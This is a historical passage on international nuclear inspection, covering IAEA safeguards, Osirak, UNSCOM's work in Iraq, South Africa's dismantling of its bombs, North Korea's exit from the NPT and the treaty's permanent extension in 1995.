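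Euratom's inspectors were probably easier to accept because the governments they inspected had helped set up the system and could see a neighbour with nuclear weapons submitting its civilian plants to the same checks. But countries outside Euratom had to trust a group of allies to report one another's violations. The IAEA took independent measurements to give them grounds for that trust.

President Lyndon Johnson answered the complaint about competitors in December 1967 by offering to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. He said the United States was not asking others to accept safeguards it would refuse for itself. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The resulting agreements took effect in 1978 for Britain and 1980 for the United States. Similar agreements took effect for France in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985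 and China in 1989.

These voluntary offers were useful diplomatically but weak as inspection. A state that openly makes bombs in one plant has little reason to divert material secretly from another, so inspectors learn almost nothing by finding no diversion there. The agency also had little money for such visits and selected only a few plants. The firms in those plants did face the same inspections as their German and Japanese competitors, and Bonn and Tokyo had wanted at least that much.

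### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The reactor had not yet started up. Iraq had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors had visited that January and found all the nuclear material in order. Israel's government, led by Menachem Begin, argued that Iraq intended to use the reactor to make bombs and that inspection would not prevent this.

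Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, gave the US Senate a technical version of the argument later that month. He said Iraq could place ordinary uranium around the reactor's core and turn some of it into plutonium. Iraq had bought uranium concentrate abroad, and the full safeguards procedures did not yet apply to material at that early stage of processing. Inspectors would come only a few times a year, with advance notice, and Iraq could reject inspectors because of their nationality. IAEA officials answered that the uranium needed would be hard to hide from inspectors and cameras, that French technicians would be working at the site for years, and that the agency planned to visit more often once the reactor was running. The reactor never ran, so nobody can say who was right about Osirak itself.

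The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The agency's officials were defending their chances of detecting a diversion, which may well have been good. Begin thought detection was not enough, because it would help only if other governments acted on it in time, and he did not expect them to. In 1946, Baruch had worried about the same interval between discovery and response.

On 19 June the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and described it as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It also called on Israel, which had stayed outside the NPT and had an uninspected reactor at Dimona, to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Israel did not do so. Iraq remained in the treaty and continued to admit inspectors to its declared sites, while it moved its effort to make bomb material to undeclared sites.

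## 1991 to 2003: inspection imposed on Iraq

After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein gave his nuclear programme more resources and told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Avoiding that help ruled out plutonium and left them with uranium enrichment, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings. The parts of the programme that IAEA inspectors had missed came to light only after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The Security Council then made inspection a condition of the ceasefire.

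### What routine inspectors had missed

Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad where the IAEA regularly inspected a research reactor. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) describes undeclared installations "virtually next door" to that reactor and a network of others around the country. Iraqi scientists had tried three ways of enriching uranium: gas centrifuges, a chemical process, and calutrons, which use large magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium atom. They had also extracted a little plutonium without declaring it.

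Routine inspections covered only declared material, so the inspectors could check the reactor's fuel but not enter the neighbouring buildings. They had no evidence to justify a special inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later ran the IAEA, compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold".

Safeguards did not fully secure even the material Iraq had declared. After the invasion of Kuwait, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. Hirsch reports that Iraq planned to divert highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors would presumably have noticed the loss at their next visit, so Iraq was betting that it could finish a bomb before anyone could act. The war interrupted the work.

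Before the war, outside analysts estimated that Iraq would need at least four or five years to make enough material for a bomb. Afterwards David Kay, who led some of the first inspections, told the US Senate that Iraq had been only 12 to 18 months away. None of Iraq's three enrichment methods had yet produced usable material, so Kay's figure was also a guess, but nobody disputed the scale of the hidden program. Its discovery led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol.

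### Powers without a bargain

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything connected with nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and a special IAEA team with the nuclear one. The formal ceasefire would take effect only when Iraq accepted these terms, which it did on 6 April.

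An exchange of letters in May set out what the inspectors could do. Iraq first rejected the terms as an infringement of its sovereignty, then accepted them under pressure from the Council. In October, Resolution 715 added long-term monitoring of Iraqi industry. Together these rules went far beyond the model agreement of 1971.

| | Model agreement of 1971 | Iraq after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors go | Agreed points in declared plants | Any place UNSCOM designates |
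| Notice | Usually a day to a week | None needed |
| Choice of inspectors | The state can refuse individuals | Iraq must accept everyone |
| Bomb-usable nuclear material | Stays with its owner | The IAEA takes custody and removes it |
| When the arrangement ends | When the state leaves the NPT | When the Security Council decides |

Iraq lost nearly all its practical control over who could enter its territory and what they could see. Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador who oversaw the drafting, thought the resolution treated Iraq as a defeated state with no sovereign right to resist. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist who has studied the Iraqi records, compared it in a lecture to the disarmament of Germany after the First World War. Iraq consented in a limited sense, as Germany had by signing at Versailles, but this gave Iraqi officials little reason to regard the arrangement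 as fair.

Iraq did have a reason to comply. The UN had imposed sweeping sanctions on the country, which before the war had imported about 70% of its food, medicine and farm chemicals. Paragraph 22 of the resolution promised to end the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. But any permanent member could veto that agreement, and three of the five had just fought Iraq. The paragraph did not cover most goods going into Iraq, which the Council would decide on in light of the government's "policies and practices", a phrase that could mean almost anything.

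### The stand-offs of 1991 and the secret destruction

Iraq's senior scientists advised Kamil to declare everything, since inspectors with unlimited access were bound to find programmes that employed thousands of people. Kamil decided to declare only what he thought outsiders already knew. In its first declaration, Iraq therefore listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles, and denied having a biological programme. Braut-Hegghammer found memos in which Iraqi intelligence officers complained about how hard it was to invent innocent explanations for so many buildings.

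The cover-up failed almost at once. In late June 1991, inspectors tried to stop a convoy carrying calutrons away from a site. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors had already photographed the equipment. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the government the excuse that it might have misread the resolution. Iraqi officials insisted that the country had no nuclear weapons programme, but within days they admitted that it had one.

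In September, inspectors found a large archive on the bomb programme. Iraqi officials took back some of the papers, and when the inspectors refused to surrender a second set, the officials held the team in the parking lot for four days. The officials relented after the Council's president threatened enforcement, according to the United Nations chronology.

That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed many of the missiles and chemical weapons it had not declared, along with most of the records that could have proved the destruction. The resolution required Iraq to destroy such weapons under international supervision, and inspectors did not learn what it had done until March 1992. Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they revealed even more weapons. They may have expected a short inspection that would find nothing and end the sanctions. Instead, the secret destruction meant that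 inspectors could never be sure how much Iraq had once had.

The confrontations continued in July 1992, when Iraq kept a team out of the Ministry of Agriculture for more than three weeks, long enough, according to the inspectors' later evidence, to remove whatever was inside. In January 1993 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly its own aircraft into the country, but gave way after American, British and French air raids. Yet the disarmament was going well. Between 1992 and 1994 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large quantities of chemical agents and the equipment for making them, and Iraq let the IAEA demolish Al-Atheer, where scientists had worked on the design of a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer reports that by 1992 inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. In November 1993, after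 two years of calling the long-term monitoring unlawful, Iraq accepted it, hoping that the sanctions would end.

### The disclosures of 1995

The sanctions did not end. In 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to press for their removal, but had to back down. By early 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme, and Saddam's advisers argued about whether to admit it. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought an admission would help France and Russia argue for lifting sanctions. Kamil warned that it would reopen every other file, because Iraq had hidden its biological weapons in its accounts of its chemical weapons. As a compromise, Iraq admitted on 1 July that it had made biological agents but falsely denied putting them into weapons, a denial that inspectors were unlikely to believe.

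Even so, support for the sanctions was fading. In early August, Kamil quarrelled with Saddam's relatives and fled to Jordan, where he talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Officials in Baghdad didn't know how much he would reveal, so they gathered the hidden documents, microfilm and computer disks, locked them in a henhouse on a chicken farm that Kamil owned, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. Iraq admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and disclosed the 1990 crash programme for a nuclear bomb.

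A 2004 CIA review, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, concluded that the disclosures were a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, however, UNSCOM had not suspected some of what they revealed, and Western analysts decided that Iraq was better at deception than they had thought.

### Presidential sites and the December bombing

UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden things, which led its inspectors to the security services, elite military units and buildings around Saddam. In March 1996 Iraq delayed teams at five sites for up to 17 hours. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside another site filmed people burning documents and tipping ash into a river. The Council repeatedly condemned such obstruction, though a chronology by the Washington Institute, an American research group, describes its response as one of "diminishing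 vigor".

Later that year Iraq declared a group of "presidential sites" off limits, and in November it expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated a compromise that let UNSCOM enter the eight sites under special procedures in return for a promise to respect Iraq's concerns about security and dignity. The inspectors completed their first visits by 4 April, and in May the Council welcomed the improved access.

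The larger dispute was about how inspections could end. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In August 1998 Iraq announced it would stop cooperating, and in October the US Congress made removing Saddam official policy.

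Iraq broke off all work with UNSCOM on 31 October and let it resume two weeks later under threat of attack. According to the Irish Times' *The key dates in the arms dispute*, the UN ordered the inspectors out on 16 December, after they had concluded that Iraq was still refusing to cooperate. American and British air strikes began within hours and lasted four days. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return. Many accounts, including *Sanctions with Inspectors*, wrongly describe Saddam as having kicked them out.

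### Espionage through inspection

Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that some of them had been helping American intelligence, whether they knew it or not. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had listened to the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence through UNSCOM. According to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), they said it was a by-product of the search for weapons and not part of a plan to overthrow Saddam.

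The eavesdropping had begun as UNSCOM's own project. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, told the Boston Globe that the UN had controlled it until the spring of 1998. The United States then took over with the approval of Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, and by July it could listen remotely. Butler denied that his team had helped with spying.

In March, the Washington Post published a more damaging report. It described a separate American operation that UNSCOM had not known about and that collected information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged gathering intelligence and maintained that all of it supported UNSCOM, but refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had been told. According to press reports summarised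 by the Arms Control Association, intelligence from inspections also helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing. That claim came from sources in Annan's office and is less certain than the eavesdropping, which American officials confirmed.

Better discipline might have prevented the second operation, but some of the overlap was hard to avoid. The organisations that had destroyed and hidden Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam, so an inspector who listened to their radios for news of hidden missiles would also learn how they moved him. Ritter said his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. Iraq could not check that, and it knew that the government lending UNSCOM much of its equipment wanted Saddam gone.

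The reports made Iraq's stated reasons for refusing to cooperate seem more legitimate in retrospect. When Iraq demanded in October 1997 that American staff leave and that UNSCOM stop using an American U-2 spy plane, the demands had seemed a pretext. But Iraq had other reasons to resist besides espionage. It was moving calutrons and confiscating documents in 1991, years before the radio monitoring began, and in private Saddam's advisers complained at least as much about the sanctions.

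The spying reports badly damaged UNSCOM. Diplomats told Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, that they doubted the inspection system would survive. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors would be UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Iraq would not admit them either. By 2002 some newspapers were again calling the spying merely an Iraqi allegation, as the media watchdog FAIR complained.

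### The inspectors return

Inspectors returned to Iraq after four years, under the threat of invasion. In November 2002 the Security Council's Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and inspections resumed on the 27th. UNMOVIC, led by Blix, was responsible for chemical, biological and missile inspections, and the IAEA, led by ElBaradei, was responsible for nuclear ones.

On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had never inspected before. Its radiation survey vehicles had covered some 2,000 kilometres in the previous three weeks. Industry at most sites had decayed badly since 1998, which in itself made a revived bomb programme less likely.

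The agency also tested the specific claims that other governments had made:

- **Aluminium tubes.** Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of strong tubes, which some governments thought were for centrifuges. Design papers, purchase records and samples all pointed to an attempt to copy an 81-millimetre rocket. The agency thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for centrifuges anyway.
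- **Uranium from Niger.** Inspectors compared the documents that described a sale with genuine letters from Niger's government, checking the format, contents and signatures. They concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the documents were not authentic.
- **Magnets.** None of the magnets that Iraq had declared could go straight into a centrifuge. The agency was still looking into this question.

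The IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". ElBaradei did not present this finding as final and asked to continue the inspections. Interviews remained a weak point, because Iraqi scientists had insisted on taping them and keeping the tapes. Two had agreed to talk without an escort or a recording, but only in the previous ten days. The scientists had reason to be careful, since a wrong word could anger their own government or help to start a war.

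Blix told the same meeting that resolving the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years, according to the United Nations. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, before those months had passed.

The occupiers searched the country and found no stockpiles and no active programmes. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, which summarises the later evidence, Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards. On the nuclear question, inspectors with a little over three months on the ground had come closer to the truth than the governments that doubted them. But they had also been studying Iraq's nuclear industry since 1991, a head start that inspectors have had in few other countries.

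### Why Iraq could not prove it

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers an explanation for why Iraq behaved as if it still had banned weapons when it had none left. It argues that a state that has cheated and then stopped faces a bad choice. Admitting more confirms that it lied before and makes sanctions relief less likely, while admitting nothing leaves both the suspicion and the sanctions in place.

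The secret destruction of 1991 made this much worse. UNSCOM tried to make a material balance for weapons, much as IAEA inspectors do for plutonium, by comparing what Iraq had made or bought with what it had used or destroyed. Suppose Iraq had owned 100 warheads, and inspectors had destroyed 60 and identified the fragments of another 30. They could not tell whether Iraq had blown up the last 10 or buried them. Because there were few records and fragments, Iraq could narrow this gap in 2003 by answering honestly, but could not close it.

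Each late admission also weakened the evidence from later inspections. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq is hiding weapons, and an 80% chance that inspectors would find them if it were. If inspectors search and find nothing, the chance that Iraq is hiding weapons falls to about 17%. If the analyst thinks inspectors would have only a 30% chance of finding them, it falls to about 41%. These numbers are invented, but the disclosures of 1995 moved analysts in this direction, from roughly the higher level of confidence in inspectors towards the lower one. Iraqi officials understood part of this. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes Gudrun Harrer's example of a fibre-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Declaring it would only have made them ask what else was missing.

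Braut-Hegghammer also found that Saddam could not make his own state comply. When he ordered full cooperation, some officials assumed he did not mean it. The head of Iraq's monitoring directorate spent hours in early 2003 pleading with his staff to do as the inspectors asked. People hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said the weapons were gone. An order never to mention nerve gas, which Iraq no longer had, was meant to avoid trouble but looked to inspectors like an attempt to remove evidence.

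A rival explanation is that Saddam was bluffing because he wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. UN inspectors suggested this as early as 1992, and American investigators reached the same view after the invasion. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for it in Saddam's recorded meetings, which are mostly about sanctions and what the Americans already knew. Bluffing may have played a small part, but it isn't needed to explain what is in the records.

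### Did coercion disarm Iraq or trap it?

There is a good case that coercion worked. Mahdi Obeidi, one of Iraq's leading nuclear scientists, recalled that Saddam ordered the centrifuge programme to restart right after the war. Saddam dropped the idea when Resolution 687 threatened renewed force. Even after the inspectors left in 1998, officials turned down scientists who proposed new weapons work, saying it would violate UN resolutions. Braut-Hegghammer judges that sanctions and inspections together were very effective.

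Inspection's share of the credit is harder to determine. Bombing had wrecked the nuclear plants before any inspector arrived, and sanctions weakened the industry that might have rebuilt them. Iraq destroyed many of its hidden weapons itself, apparently so that inspectors would have nothing to find. The method also did terrible harm. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes how the sanctions deepened a humanitarian crisis and punished civilians for a government they could hardly influence.

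*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that the main failure lay with the governments that could not promise Iraq relief from sanctions. A threat works only if its target believes that complying will end the punishment, and Iraq's leaders stopped believing this. The chapter criticizes the cheater's dilemma for blaming Iraqi disorder too much and these governments too little. The evidence for this is strong after 1997, when American officials said openly that compliance would not be enough to end the sanctions. There is also some evidence for the earlier years, because Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, later said that lifting the sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders.

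But until July 1995 Iraq denied that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme, and until August it denied having loaded the agents into weapons, so suspicion was still justified. France and Russia were ready to reward partial progress, and sanctions relief looked possible that summer, but Iraq's lies did much to end that chance. The return of inspectors in 2002 also fits the argument poorly, as the chapter acknowledges, because the threat of invasion got them in without any credible promise in return.

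The two readings fit different parts of the record. Threats made Iraq destroy its weapons and, later, admit inspectors. But Iraqi leaders expected the truth to bring more punishment, so threats did not make them give a full account early, when it could still have been checked.

Whether a fuller account would have prevented the invasion depends on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the first group is right, a few more months of inspection might have mattered. President Bush's private remarks suggest that the chance was small. His last ultimatum demanded that Saddam leave the country, not that he hand over weapons or documents, and that month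 Bush said in private that American forces would go in even if Saddam left.

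## 1991 to 2006: South Africa opens up, North Korea leaves and the treaty becomes permanent

The Security Council forced inspectors on Iraq after it lost the Gulf War. In the same years, South Africa and North Korea dealt with inspectors under the ordinary comprehensive agreement. South Africa showed them more than the agreement required. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT rather than let them examine two sites, and ten years later it left. In between, the treaty's members agreed to make it permanent.

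### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for use in mining. Its government was isolated because of apartheid and feared the Cuban forces in Angola, which eventually numbered 50,000. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, described a strategy in three stages. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had bombs. If someone threatened its territory, it would secretly tell powers such as the United States about them. If those powers did not help, it would announce the bombs or test one underground. The government built six bombs for about $200 million and never went beyond the first stage.

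F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered an end to the programme. Technicians melted down the uranium from the bombs and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT that July, and it signed its safeguards agreement on 16 September. De Klerk kept the bombs' existence secret until 24 March 1993.

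### Reconstructing fifteen years of production

The inspectors who arrived in November 1991 had to find out whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, which it had made in a pilot plant that ran for about 15 years. They began with a material balance for uranium-235, which had to include the depleted uranium left over from enrichment.

The uranium-235 accounts did not balance. According to Stumpf, more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did, and nobody had measured their contents accurately because they were worth so little. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.025 percentage points in the measured enrichment amounts to 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity.

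The inspectors therefore worked out how much the plant could have made. South Africa first offered them only some of the operating records. They asked for more, including figures for electricity use, and received them, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). States have to keep such records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The team examined thousands of them to establish when each part of the plant had run or stood idle and how much uranium had been lost in chemical reactions. Since an idle plant enriches nothing, the records set an upper limit on what South Africa could have produced.

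In September 1993 the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared amount. The method depended on luck as well as cooperation. In *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, a collection of inspectors' recollections from the American laboratory PNNL, one inspector calls it "extremely fortunate" that the South Africans had kept such detailed records.

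After de Klerk's announcement, the inspectors also checked the weapons programme. South Africa had already destroyed most of the secret documents and sensitive parts, much as Iraq had done in 1991. But it still had the uranium, and both the Atomic Energy Corporation and the bomb factory had recorded the transfers between them. The inspectors compared the two sets of records and concluded that all the bomb material had gone back to the Corporation. They also matched the numbers on surviving parts with the log books for each weapon. Some gaps remained because nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices.

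Inspectors had access to every site but did not always understand what they saw. In 1992 they asked to visit an air force range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a corrugated metal building. Their hosts told them that the air force used it as a store and workshop. The building matches a shed that, by Stumpf's later account, South Africa had put over one of its two shafts for testing bombs. The inspectors took samples and correctly found no evidence of a nuclear test, since South Africa had never carried one out there, but they reported nothing about a shaft.

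### Why openness was cheap

Stumpf argued that the NPT applies only from the day a state joins, and that South Africa therefore had no duty to disclose bombs it had already dismantled. South Africa still gave inspectors a standing invitation to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and from March 1993 it let them into the former weapons sites. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, it had waited until then partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

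By 1993 South Africa had little to lose by being open. The bombs and most of the secret design information were gone, and Cuban troops had left Angola. The government was negotiating an end to apartheid and wanted to rejoin international trade and diplomacy. Many observers also suspect that de Klerk did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress, a motive that Stumpf does not mention. Inspections allowed a government that had already disarmed to prove it, which Iraq could not do.

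The effect of outside pressure is harder to judge. The United States cut off fuel for a South African research reactor in 1976, and Stumpf believed that this lost Washington what little influence it had and pushed South Africa towards the bomb. He said the programme officially switched from peaceful explosives to weapons in about 1977, which fits his argument. But the inspectors, who had the programme's documents and interviewed its staff, dated the switch to 1974, two years before the cut-off.

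South Africa also kept its uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) cites estimates that the country declared about 800 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1991, about 400 kg of it enriched to 80% or more. The 400 kg contained at least 320 kg of uranium-235, or nearly 13 significant quantities. A government reply published by the People's Assembly, a website that follows South Africa's parliament, confirms that the country still holds highly enriched uranium. Instruments linked to Vienna monitor it around the clock. A future government that wanted bombs would therefore already have highly enriched uranium, though inspectors would probably notice quickly if it removed the material.

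### North Korea's declaration fails a test

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allows about 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. In May 1992 it declared its nuclear material, including about 90 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single run in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left from separating it. Newly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one type of plutonium atom decays into americium at nearly 5% a year, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation instead of one. The plutonium and the waste also did not match, which suggested that there was more plutonium somewhere, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The inspectors could not tell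 whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms.

Waste from the missing runs would have helped them find out, and two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex seemed to hold some. North Korea said the buildings there were military and refused to let inspectors in. According to the IAEA, its head, Hans Blix, first tried to arrange an informal visit, which he thought would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection. On 9 February 1993 he demanded a special inspection, the first the agency had sought at an undeclared site. North Korea rejected the demand, and the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed it on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accusing the agency of bias.

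On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. A week later the IAEA offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites during the inspection, but this made no difference. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It threatened no penalty, and China had refused to endorse stronger steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*.

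North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, after talks with the United States and one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Western governments still considered it a member with all its duties. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, North Korea maintained that it had already left and had only put the departure on hold to negotiate.

For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor, which it had said was the original fuel from 1986. Measurements of selected rods could have tested that claim, because replacement rods would have spent less time in the reactor. But North Korea removed the fuel in a way that made it impossible to reconstruct the rods' history. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon.

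### The freeze and the exit

A visit by former US president Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two modern power reactors and deliveries of heavy fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

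The agreement postponed the inspection that had started the dispute, because North Korea did not have to comply fully with safeguards until key parts for the new reactors were due to arrive. After long delays, the builders planned to deliver these parts in mid-2005. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that checking North Korea's 1992 declaration would take three to four years, so the work had to begin by mid-2002 at the latest. North Korea refused to discuss it.

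The freeze still achieved a good deal. For eight years North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon, and it never finished the two larger reactors. But the inspectors there could not see what it was doing elsewhere. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium. The consortium building the new reactors suspended oil deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea declared the freeze over. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

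On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, reasoning that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. Other members could have insisted on a new notice period, which would have kept North Korea in the treaty until April, but they never agreed on a common position. In February the IAEA's Board again referred the case to the Security Council, which expressed "concern".

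On 9 October 2006, more than 13 years after Blix asked to see the two sites, North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. Five days later the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that the country return to the NPT. Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but North Korea made them leave in April 2009 and has admitted none since.

The agency now monitors the programme through satellite images and the state's publicity photographs. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency used photographs of a visit by Kim Jong-un, the country's leader, to identify a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 groups of linked centrifuges. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that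 North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more.

Other figures for North Korea's arsenal vary widely. In August President Trump put it at 57 weapons. South Korea's defence minister told parliament it was 80 to 120, then explained that the figure came from a private institute, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). In November Kim called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

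### The bargain of 1995

When North Korea left, the NPT had been permanent for less than eight years. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which Article X required its members to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In the 1960s, several industrial states, including Italy and West Germany, had been unwilling to permanently accept a lower status than the nuclear powers.

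By 1995 most of these states wanted a permanent treaty, and the main doubts came from developing countries. Many feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons "in perpetuity", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. As long as the treaty had to be renewed, developing countries could threaten to withhold their votes.

The record of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) lists three rival drafts. Canada's, for indefinite extension, had 111 sponsors. Indonesia and 13 other states proposed repeated terms of 25 years, and Mexico wanted to attach disarmament commitments to an extension. Canada's draft could have passed, since it needed only 90 votes from the treaty's 178 members. But dozens of votes against a permanent treaty would have weakened its legitimacy from the start. South Africa, which had joined the treaty less than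 four years earlier, and Indonesia offered a compromise that linked the extension to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles.

On 11 May the conference adopted the whole package without a vote. In return for permanence, the non-nuclear-weapon states received several promises:

- a treaty banning all nuclear tests by the end of 1996
- early talks on a ban on producing material for bombs
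- "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear weapons
- more thorough reviews of the treaty every five years
- support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction

A month earlier, the five nuclear powers had also promised, with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. The Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995) describes the package as "politically binding", which is weaker than a legal duty.

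The nuclear powers have kept these promises only in part. American and Russian arsenals shrank considerably after 1995, and diplomats finished the test ban on time. But the ban has never taken effect, because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. Talks on banning the production of bomb material stalled, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be meeting the treaty's duty to disarm. The last three review conferences, the latest in 2026, ended without an agreed document.

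The non-nuclear-weapon states thus gave up their best means of pressure for promises they could not enforce. They did get something else they wanted, since most of them had more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from a permanent treaty. But a state that accepted permanence mainly because of the promises has a fair complaint.

### Why states can still leave a permanent treaty

The 1995 decision removed the treaty's expiry date but did not change each member's right to withdraw. Under Article X.1, a state "exercising its national sovereignty" may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and say what the events are.

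Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace this clause to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which has nearly the same wording. The drafters of the NPT added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. These additions give other governments time to react, but the departing state alone decides whether the events are extraordinary. The Council can treat a withdrawal as a threat to peace and impose penalties, provided that no permanent member uses its veto. The states that wrote the NPT chose not to bind themselves forever, although the judges in the *Wimbledon* case had accepted that a sovereign state could do so.

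A comprehensive agreement lasts only as long as NPT membership, so Joyner (2012), an international lawyer, concludes that a state's safeguards duties end once its withdrawal takes effect. He acknowledges that some commentators disagree, but the wording supports his reading. A state can therefore build enrichment plants and stockpile uranium under inspection, give notice of withdrawal and, three months later, keep both free of safeguards. This matters beyond North Korea because members of Iran's parliament have drafted laws to leave the treaty.

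### Proposals to close the exit

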